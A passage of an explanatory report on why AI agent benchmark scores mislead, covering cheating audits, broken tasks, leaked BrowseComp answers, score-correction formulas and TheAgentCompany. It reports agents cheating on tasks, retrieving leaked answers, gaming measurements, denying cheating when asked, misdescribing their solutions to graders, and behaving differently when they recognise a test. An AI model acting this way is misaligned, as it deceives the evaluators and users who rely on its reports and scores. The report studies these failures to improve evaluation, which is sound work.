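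The drop from 41.5% to 26.1% probably overstates how much cheating inflated the score. An agent that looked up a solution might have solved the task anyway, but the solve rate doesn't count that attempt as a success. In a second condition, the prompt told the agents to solve the challenge legitimately, and the solve rate rose to 36.0%. In a third, with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, it was 34.4%. If these figures are closer to what the agents can do honestly, cheating inflated the score by about 6 or 7 percentage points, less than half of the 15-point gap.

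That estimate resembles the one Shao and colleagues recommend, which is the score with a shortcut minus the score without it. It is imperfect because the prompts discouraged the shortcut but left it available, and eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the severe warning. The instructions may also have changed other behaviour, and the standard-prompt average leaves out one model whose run failed.

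How often models exploit flaws in scoring depends heavily on the test. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's finding that models did so in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 30% on another. In an April 2026 audit of eight agent benchmarks, a UC Berkeley team built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without repairing any software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace an audit.

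### When one model generation cheats less than the next

Cheating distorts the trend only if its effect on scores changes between models. The Dreadnode results allow a rough check because they include successive models from the same companies. The figures below are numbers of tasks out of 23.

| Model | All passes, baseline | Clean passes, baseline | Clean passes, standard warning | Clean passes, severe warning |
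|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |

The three Claude models look equally good when all passes are counted. On clean baseline passes they get steadily worse, falling from 15 to 8, and under the standard warning they get steadily better, rising from 12 to 20. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues treat differences of four tasks or fewer as noise. Both changes are larger than that, so the choice of condition alone can reverse the trend.

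Cheating became more common across these models, rising from a quarter of Opus 4.6's baseline passes to more than half of Opus 4.8's. This didn't raise scores, because Opus 4.6 already passed nearly everything. Opus 4.8 seems to have taken shortcuts on tasks it could do, since it solved 20 of them honestly when told to.

The comparison between the two OpenAI models is clearer. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by nine tasks when all baseline passes were counted, and by eight or nine when only clean passes under either warning were counted. GPT-5.4's score was more inflated, but the improvement was still about as large as in the ordinary pass rates.

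Newer models may cheat much less. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reported on 6 December that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of the month. Gray Swan's researchers ran 20 models on 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs with cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives 4.1% for both Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

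Gray Swan counts more than unearned passes as cheating. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. That is a bad way to do the job, but it wouldn't necessarily inflate a benchmark score.

These results mainly compare one developer with another. In Dreadnode's July baseline, Anthropic's models attempted to cheat the most, on 44.2% of tasks. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with Gray Swan's 4.1% because the tasks, instructions and definitions all differ. The cheating rate of Google's models may have fallen over time. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, although these may not be equivalent products.

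If cheating has fallen, comparing scores between generations now understates progress, whereas critics usually fear that it overstates it. Suppose an older model properly completes 50 out of 100 tasks and passes another 15 by shortcuts, while its successor properly completes 62 and passes one by a shortcut. The score falls from 65% to 63%, even though the newer model properly completes 12 more tasks. Comparisons between companies are less reliable too, because a model that doesn't take shortcuts can score lower than a less capable one that does.

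A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are very tentative, according to peralice, and this comparison used only one test environment. In peralice's wider set of tests, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time, against 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a model's measured cheating rate also depends on which tests are used.

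*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic has said little about which way this changes the model's behaviour. If it makes agents more honest on benchmarks, the scores become better measures of what an agent can do, but they would still be a poor guide to how often it takes shortcuts for a user who never mentions a test.

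### How much cheating transcript audits miss

Solve rates depend on how well cheating is detected. Dreadnode's researchers first had a language model read every transcript, but it missed evidence in runs of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. They then added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the language model recheck runs where the two disagreed, and had a human review the remaining cases.

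*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and several universities, tested language models at this kind of detection. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a model to reach the best possible score. Every transcript includes at least one command that games the measurement. In 41 transcripts, the agent gamed the measurement unprompted. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert such commands into a real transcript and adjust the later output to match.

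The offending commands are hard to find. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands is one. The detector has to name the exact commands. Of the eight models tested, the best, Claude Opus 5, found 72.6% of the offending commands on average, and 69.7% of the commands it flagged were actually offending. The weakest, GLM-5.2, found 33.0%.

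An auditor who wants a solve rate only needs to know whether a run contains cheating, which is easier than identifying the command responsible. A detector might flag the right run but point to the wrong command, so its success rate on the easier task could be higher than 72.6%. However, the researchers used a language model to find candidates for the 41 natural cases, so the benchmark excludes any cheating too subtle for that model to detect. This may make detectors look better than they are.

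HackBench also has no transcripts of honest runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags them. That rate matters because most runs in many evaluations are honest. If 5% of runs involve cheating, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 5% of the honest runs, nearly half of the runs it flags will be honest.

Human readers can also be misled. In the Fable 5.2 study, on a first skim of the runs that a grader had flagged, the model's explanations were convincing enough that the flags looked like bugs. Closer inspection showed that the explanations misdescribed the model's solutions.

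Instead of reading transcripts, some researchers plant a shortcut and have software record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for command-line tasks. Every case it records is a genuine use of the planted shortcut, but the method misses any other form of cheating, so its rates are lower bounds. It suits comparisons between model generations because every model has access to the same shortcut and the results don't depend on a reader's judgement.

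### Correct work marked wrong

Some benchmarks have at least as many errors that lower scores as errors that raise them, though unearned passes get most of the attention. The airline section of τ-bench has both kinds. It can pass agents that do nothing, and 24 of its 50 tasks have faults, including labelling errors, where the outcome recorded as correct is wrong. Accuracy rises when those tasks are removed, and Rabanser and colleagues used the cleaned version for their reliability study.

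Wrong answer keys limit how high an agent can score. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24 faulty tasks, a perfect agent would score 52%. Improvement would also look smaller. An agent that went from solving half of the 26 sound tasks to solving all of them would gain 50 percentage points on those tasks but only 26 on the full set, rising from 26% to 52%. In practice, an agent may pass a faulty task by making the same mistake that is in the key.

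A low score can mean that a task is hard or that it is broken. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they had an AI agent design benchmarks and rewarded it for difficulty. One version of a benchmark on replies to peer reviewers lowered the score to 47.4, the lowest of the run up to then, but failed a separate check on whether the tasks were feasible, so the next version built on an earlier one instead. Before testing any agent, the researchers also required a reference solution to score at least 0.9 out of 1 under the benchmark's own grader. This requirement is a practical form of the solver program that Zhu and colleagues recommend.

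The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench, after people had filtered out broken and underspecified tasks. In February 2026 the company announced that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest coding models. Ganhotra (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Some tests rejected correct repairs because of a detail the task never stated, such as the name of a helper function. Others checked for behaviour the task description left out. The tasks had also been public for so long that a high score might reflect memorisation.

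The faulty tests lower scores and the leaked solutions raise them, but these errors don't simply cancel out. An agent that repairs the software correctly but differently from the original may fail a test that requires a particular function name, while an agent that has memorised the original repair will use that name and pass. A faulty test can therefore reward memorisation over skill. This may decide the ranking among the top agents, which have few ordinary failures left.

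OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew that advice too in July 2026, after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The broken tasks can explain only part of that rise. About 70 of every 100 tasks are sound. Real progress would be smallest if all of the earlier agent's passes were on sound tasks and the later agent passed all 30 broken ones. In that case, the earlier agent passed 23.3 of the 70 sound tasks, or 33%, and the later agent, which passed 80.3 tasks in total, passed 50.3 of them, or 72%. The score on sound tasks therefore rose by at least about 39 points.

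By this calculation, broken tasks alone can't account for the rise, but other causes remain possible. In April, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation alongside its own SWE-Bench Pro score. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the creators of the coding benchmark DeepSWE judged 18% to 25% of passes by Claude Opus models to be unearned. To reach the later score, agents must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, so either some of the faults made the tests too lenient or the agents had seen the expected solutions.

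### Correcting a score for known errors

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs in each direction, a short formula recovers the true success rate. Epidemiologists use the same one to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true success rate, f the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and g the share of real successes that it fails. The score consists of the successes it recognises plus the failures it lets through:

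score = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (score − f) / (1 − f − g)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people re-grade a sample of runs and find that the grader passes 15% of failures and fails 10% of successes. An agent that scores 30% then has a true success rate of (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 20%. Out of 100 tasks, that agent completes 20, of which the grader passes 18, and fails 80, of which the grader passes 12, for a total of 30 passes.

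| Score | True success rate | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 60% | None |
| 75% | 80% | 5 points too low |

The grader's two kinds of error cancel out when an agent's true success rate is f / (f + g), which is 60% here. The grader overstates the success rate of agents below that level and understates it for agents above. An audit that found inflated scores two years ago may be a bad guide to the same benchmark today, even if the grader hasn't changed, because agents may have improved since.

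Wrongly failed and wrongly passed runs both shrink measured progress. The difference between two scores equals the true difference multiplied by (1 − f − g), so in the example a real gain of 60 points, from 20% to 80%, appears as a gain of 45. If the newer agent is better at fooling the grader, its score of 75% includes more unearned passes, and its real gain is smaller than 60 points. But the measured 45 points would overstate the real gain only if the newer agent's false-pass rate were more than 47%, up from 15%.

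Correcting the score by dividing by 0.75 also enlarges its sampling error. On 100 tasks, a raw score of 60% has a margin of error of just under 10 points either way, which grows to about 13 after correction. The real margin is wider, because the error rates used in the correction are also estimates.

The error rates also have to come from similar agents on similar tasks, so Fara-7B's rates could not be used to correct GPT-5's WebVoyager score. When the errors come from identifiable tasks, as in τ-bench, it is better to repair or drop those tasks and recalculate the score than to apply an average correction to every task.

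### Audit trails for leaderboards

Readers can rarely make these corrections because benchmark creators and AI companies seldom publish the information needed. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which requirements the tests assume but the instructions omit, what steps were taken against leaks, and what uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also give a score for that part.

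This would have exposed the problems with SWE-bench Verified much sooner. It works less well for cheating, which happens in individual runs and can differ between two models even on a task with no flaws. To account for cheating, Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to publish the solve rate alongside the pass rate. Four of the seven companies whose models they tested evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of the four reports having audited those results for cheating. Evaluators would also have to publish the detector's error rates, since an audit that misses a quarter of the cheating overstates the solve rate.

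The most useful part of an audit trail would be the verdict on each task. OpenAI announced that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken but did not release its labels for individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can recalculate older scores on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants the same disclosure for private benchmarks, which now appear in launch announcements. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on an internal coding test without describing how it built or checked the tasks. A few faulty tasks could create or conceal a gain of under 5 points.

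## BrowseComp: hard-to-find answers, leaked answers and unreliable evidence

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the open web. It has 1,266 questions, each with one short answer, and a language model grades the agent's final answer against the reference. This leaves less room for the grading errors described so far. Most doubts about BrowseComp concern where a correct answer came from. The agent may have found it through research, memorized it during training, or come across it in a leaked copy of the benchmark.

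### Questions written backwards

According to the AI-testing company Galileo (2026), the writer of a BrowseComp question starts with a fact that is easy to verify and describes it through clues that are hard to search for. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, gives an example. The agent has to name a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is an article on the science of bread-making. Anyone who has the title can check it against the clues, but the clues don't suggest an obvious search.

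The writers also had to show that each question was hard. According to Galileo, they ran five Google searches and confirmed that the answer was not on the first page of results. InfoQ (2025) reported that they also checked that several models failed it, including GPT-4o with and without browsing, OpenAI's o1, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent.

People given up to two hours per question solved 29.2% and gave up on the rest, according to *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, a summary from the training site DAIR.AI Academy. Writers revised questions that people solved more than 40% of the time, so this figure isn't a neutral measure of human ability.

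In the first results, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% and Deep Research scored 51.5%, according to Sam Bent's blog post about the launch, *BrowseComp*. Scores in 2026 are much higher.

| Agent | Date | One agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | April 2025 | 1.9% | |
| OpenAI Deep Research | April 2025 | 51.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 74.0% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
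| Moonshot's October model | October 2026 | 92.1% | |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). In the team setup, one agent divides the work among others. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reported the 92.1% at launch, and it is the best score among the 41 models on LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. OpenAI describes its *GPT-6 Astra* as state of the art in browsing, so current models may be able to score higher.

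Developers measured all of these scores using their own scaffolds and limits. For instance, Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.7% when Anthropic let it generate up to 1 million tokens (word fragments) per question and 74.0% with up to 10 million.

### Why the first models started near zero

The low starting scores partly result from how OpenAI chose the questions. It included a question only if GPT-4o failed it, so GPT-4o was likely to score near zero whatever its ability. Models not used in the filtering don't have this handicap.

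Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, and models A and B can each answer 40% of them. The models' errors are independent, so A's failure on a question makes B no more likely to fail it. The writers discard the 400 questions that A answers. On the remaining 600, A scores 0%, while B answers 240 and scores 40%. If B came out a year after A, a chart of their scores would show a 40-point gain even though the models are equally able.

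Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the effect smaller. If both models can answer a share p of the drafts, and the correlation between their results is ρ, B's expected score on the kept questions is

p(1 − ρ)

With p at 40% and a correlation of 0.5, B scores 20%. With a correlation of 1, B fails every question that A failed and, like A, scores 0%. The formula also covers a second attempt by A, where ρ measures how reliably A repeats its own results. GPT-4o's 1.9% therefore means that it could answer few of the drafts originally, that it failed the same questions again, or both.

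The artificial gain can't be larger than p. For selection alone to explain a rise to 92%, GPT-4o would have had to answer about 92% of the drafts, which is implausible for questions that people wrote to be difficult. Selection also distorts only comparisons that involve the filtering models, so it doesn't bias the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which had no part in choosing the questions.

Deep Research is an intermediate case because the filter used an early version of it. Its score of 51.5% is therefore probably somewhat too low as a starting point, and the 41-point rise since then is probably somewhat too large.

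### Leaked answers in the search results

Researchers use the term "search-time contamination" for contamination that happens through a live search during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answers, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its published scores, after an improved detector found cases that the original one had missed.

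| Setup | Newly flagged answers | Correct when re-run without the leaks | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Not re-run | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, team | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Not re-run | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, team | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

All four corrections are under 1 point, while sampling error alone gives Opus 4.6's single-agent score a margin of about 2 points either way. The single-agent corrections may be too large, because Anthropic marked the flagged answers as wrong without re-running the questions, and the teams' results show that an agent can often find the answer without the leak.

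But these corrections cover only the cases the detector caught, and the first detector's misses show how easily leaks can go unnoticed. Anthropic also re-checked only the best single-agent setup for each model, so scores at lower token limits may still include leaked answers.

If the detector missed nine leaks for every one it flagged in the Opus team's runs, and the agents could have answered the same share of those questions without the leaks, the full correction would be roughly 30 questions, or 2.4 points. Opus 4.6's single-agent score would fall to Deep Research's 51.5% only if about 400 of its correct answers depended on leaks. Undetected leaks on that scale are very unlikely, so search-time contamination doesn't explain most of the rise.

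Studies of other benchmarks also suggest that leaks can be common and still raise scores only slightly. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to a site hosting benchmark material, pages that contain a question without its answer, and pages that contain both.

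MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, was the worst affected. An open-source agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found the question and its answer together for 507 of the 2,089 questions, or 24%. Excluding those questions lowers its score by less than 3 points, from 87.3% to about 85%, calculated from the paper's breakdown. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, but it scored 97% even without web search, compared with 99% with it.

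Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, based on the medical and biological questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 of these questions and 20.8% on the 77 without any kind of leak, but those 77 may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about 2 points to its score.

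Finding the question without its answer did not help the agent. On MedMCQA, it scored 61.7% in those cases, compared with 84.4% when its search results had only pointed to benchmark-related sites. Counting visits to suspicious websites is therefore a poor way to measure inflation. Blocking the leaked pages and rerunning the affected questions, as Anthropic did for its teams of agents, is better.

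### A fixed collection of documents

Blocking leaks one at a time is difficult because new copies keep appearing. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents, which also lets researchers repeat a test under the same conditions.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. The researchers kept 830 of the 1,266 questions. They added misleading documents by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and collecting the Google results for each. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question.

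This setup separates the agent from its retriever, the program that chooses which documents to return for a search. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a decades-old method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that matches meaning. They also ran each agent's model without search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3 retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
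| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |

Changing only the retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and more than doubled the accuracy of both Claude models. GPT-5's searches per question also fell from 23.2 to 21.7. With live Google search, GPT-5 scored 59.9%.

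These differences are large compared with leaderboard gaps, such as Opus 4.6's lead of about 10 points over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic tested both models, presumably with the same search tools, but if two companies used different search providers, the retriever alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The gap would be real for someone buying the whole product, but it wouldn't show that one model is better.

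Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question at once. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Reading the evidence is fairly easy even for a model the researchers class as non-reasoning, so most of BrowseComp's difficulty is in finding it.

The fixed collection has its own biases. Its 830 questions are those for which o3 or a student could trace the evidence, so they may be easier than the questions left out. Because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the collection may also favour models that search in a similar way. People assembled the collection around the questions, and its roughly 100,000 documents are far fewer than the web contains.

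### Answers from memory

A fixed collection doesn't prevent an agent from remembering the answer. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any search and o3 answered 19.5%, while the other models tested stayed below 8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have trained the two models on BrowseComp. Another possible explanation, from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), is that a model with very broad knowledge can work out some answers without having seen the questions.

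If BrowseComp is supposed to measure searching, remembered answers inflate its scores, and they do so more for newer models that know more. A rough correction is to look only at the questions that a model can't answer from memory. If S is its score with search and m its score without, and search never makes it lose an answer it already knew, its success rate on the remaining questions is

(S − m) / (1 − m)

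With the Qwen3 retriever, this gives 33% for GPT-4.1 and 60% for GPT-5, which narrows the gap between them from 35 points to 27. Memory accounts for part of GPT-5's lead, but GPT-5 is also much better at searching. If searching makes a model lose some answers it knew, then more of its successes came from searching, and these corrected figures are too low.

Search can make agents less accurate when it returns no supporting evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported an answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, so agents could search as usual but would find only irrelevant or misleading material. Six models had four attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On average, the models solved 26.1% of questions without search and 6.2% when they searched the reduced collection. The largest fall was for MiniMax M2.5, from 44.5%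 to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and lose direction when nothing confirms them. The agents' transcripts partly support this. More than half of the searches were based on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

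Accuracy may also have fallen because agents declined to give guesses they found no support for. BrowseComp counts declining as a failure, though a user might prefer it to an unsupported answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent withheld its guess for this reason or was misled.

To test search without help from memory, the same researchers wrote a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before they built it, such as a software flaw or a minor sports result. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp in the same scaffold. Each model's score was 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp.

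The new questions do not seem harder for people. A separate group of testers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar time. But memorised answers can't explain the whole fall in scores. GLM 5.1 lost 34 points, although it could answer only 23% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without search, even with four attempts. Partial knowledge may explain some of the rest, because a model that knows a field has a better idea of what to search for. Recent pages may also be harder to find with the agents' search tool.

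The results also allow a small test of trend inflation because they include three pairs of successive models from the same developers. Scores are percentages averaged over four attempts per question.

| Older → newer model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 → V4 Pro | 51.4 → 61.4 | 37.6 → 38.3 |
| GLM 5.0 → 5.1 | 59.0 → 68.0 | 28.5 → 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 30.5 → 31.7 |

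The newer models gained an average of 6.9 points on BrowseComp but only 2.4 on the fresh questions. This difference would be expected if part of the improvement on BrowseComp came from greater knowledge rather than better searching. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only three pairs of models, and each LiveBrowseComp score, based on 335 questions, has a margin of error of up to about 5 points either way. A one-point gain may also be harder to achieve on one benchmark than on the other.

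A better test would be to write a new set of questions every few months and run the same older and newer models on each set. If the newer models consistently led by less on the new questions than on BrowseComp, the case for trend inflation would be much stronger.

### Searching among unreliable sources

At least one reliable page supports the answer to each BrowseComp question, but ordinary searches also turn up false, irrelevant and dubious pages. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested how agents cope with such pages. They intercepted each search and had a language model write a single document in response, so they could control the document's quality in three ways.

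- **Trustworthiness** is whether the source looks credible. For an untrustworthy document, the researchers used the web address of a known misleading or fake site and a matching style, but the facts could still be correct.
- **Relevance** is whether the document addresses the search. Irrelevant documents were about another question in the data set.
- **Factuality** is whether the claims are true. False documents contained severe errors.

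The researchers varied one property at a time, so that all, half or none of the documents had it, and kept the other two at 100%. They ran 12 systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia. They tested seven combinations of settings, for a total of 33,600 runs.

Untrustworthy sources made little difference to several small open-source agents. Search-R1, for example, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly at every level. The documents were still true, so this is a good result if only accuracy matters, but it suggests that the agent ignores obvious warning signs. GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort reacted more strongly. The share of its runs that reached the limit of 100 tool calls rose from 32.0% to 62.7%, because it kept looking for better sources.

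When every document was irrelevant or false, the agent had no evidence for the correct answer, and the sensible response was to say so. Search-R1 instead answered wrongly in 79.2% of runs with irrelevant documents, compared with 19.5% with good ones. The open-source research agent DR-Tulu answered wrongly in 33.8% of runs with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones, which suggests that false documents on the right subject are harder to reject than off-topic ones.

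Accuracy alone can't separate a cautious agent from a gullible one in these conditions, so Rousseau and colleagues devised the Reliability-Aware Score. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong or badly formatted one earns 0. An agent that abstains or runs out of tool calls earns

1 − (T × R × F)

where T, R and F are the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. If all the documents are good, abstaining earns nothing. If half of them are false, it earns 0.5, and if all of them are, it earns 1.

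The table averages the results over the three properties, so the degraded figures include the runs with untrustworthy but true documents.

| System | Correct, good documents | Correct, fully degraded | Reliability-Aware Score, fully degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 83% | 41% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63% | 27% | 0.96 |
| Search-R1 | 80% | 35% | 0.37 |
| DR-Tulu | 59% | 21% | 0.30 |
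| Average of 12 systems | 66% | 30% | 0.60 |

GPT-5-nano and Search-R1 had similar accuracy on both good and degraded documents, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would rate them as nearly equal. But when the evidence was bad, Search-R1 usually gave a wrong answer, while GPT-5-nano mostly did not.

The new score also has a weakness, because it gives the same credit for running out of tool calls as for answering "I don't know". GPT-5-mini with high effort has the best score in the table, but it ran out of tool calls in nearly a third of its runs when all the documents were good, so some of its apparent caution may just be a failure to stop in time.

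When every document was false, GPT-5-mini with medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, evidently from memory, while accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero for all 12 systems. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses HotpotQA to test search agents should also test them without search. The same advice applies to BrowseComp, because the full GPT-5 knew about a quarter of its answers, although the 12 systems tested here were small models that knew few of them.

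DeepStress does not show how well the leading agents of late 2026 handle bad sources. Its artificial setup is also simpler than real search, which returns several documents at once and lets an agent compare them. Some of the documents were also not what the researchers intended. When people checked a sample, they found errors in 13 of 69 judgements of documents meant to be factual.

### What a high score supports

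*OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a summary by the AI developer tools company Weights & Biases, compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which it calls an incomplete but helpful signal of ability. A good competitive programmer can solve hard, well-defined problems but may not be good at deciding what software to build. Similarly, a 92% score on BrowseComp is good evidence that an agent can keep searching until it finds an obscure fact, especially if it scores far lower without search.

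Such persistence is useful for tasks like tracing a document or identifying a person from a few details. But in BrowseComp, agents are told in advance that a single correct answer exists, and they can use the clues to check whether they have found it. A question such as whether a new treatment is worth funding comes with neither aid. The agent has to decide which studies to trust, how to weigh conflicting results, and when the evidence is too thin to support a conclusion.

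Accuracy on BrowseComp doesn't measure these judgements, and additional measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that a more accurate model can be worse at them. With the Qwen3 retriever, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4 (42.9% against 36.1%), but cited only 56% of the supporting documents it had found, compared with 72% for Opus 4. Models also differed in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The gap was about 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 55 for GPT-4.1.

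## TheAgentCompany: office work, partial credit and small obstacles

Unlike a BrowseComp question, an office task rarely has one short answer. An employee may have to take figures from one system, ask a colleague about a gap in them, write a report and send it to the right people. TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues introduced in *The Agent Company* (2024), tests agents on tasks like these. (Xu's team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, is separate from Xue's, which tested web agents on Online-Mind2Web.) The best agent in the first version completed 24% of the tasks, while developers of web agents were soon reporting scores close to 90%. Either those high scores were inflated or TheAgentCompany tests a different kind of work.

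### A software company with simulated staff

The agent joins an imaginary software start-up. It has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and the company runs four internal web services: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project planning and RocketChat for messages. All four are open-source programs that researchers can host themselves and reset between runs, so they don't change the way live websites do.

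A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the agent's colleagues. Each colleague has a profile with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Some tasks depend on information that only a colleague can give. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. It has to ask both when they are free, find the common day and get each to accept a time.

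To choose the 175 tasks, the researchers started from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They looked for occupations that employ many people at high salaries, and left out those that require physical work. Twenty people then spent about 3,000 hours writing and testing the tasks. There are 69 tasks in programming, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas.

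Each task has several checkpoints, each worth a set number of points. One task is to install and run JanusGraph, a database program. The agent earns 1 point for downloading the code, 3 for building the program, which is the difficult part, and 2 for starting the server. Most graders are short programs that inspect files, the state of the web services or the agent's browsing history. In 51 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also does some of the grading, for example when the agent has to write a clear report.

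### How one missing point costs more than half the score

Xu and colleagues report two scores. Full completion is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial score is

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × full completion

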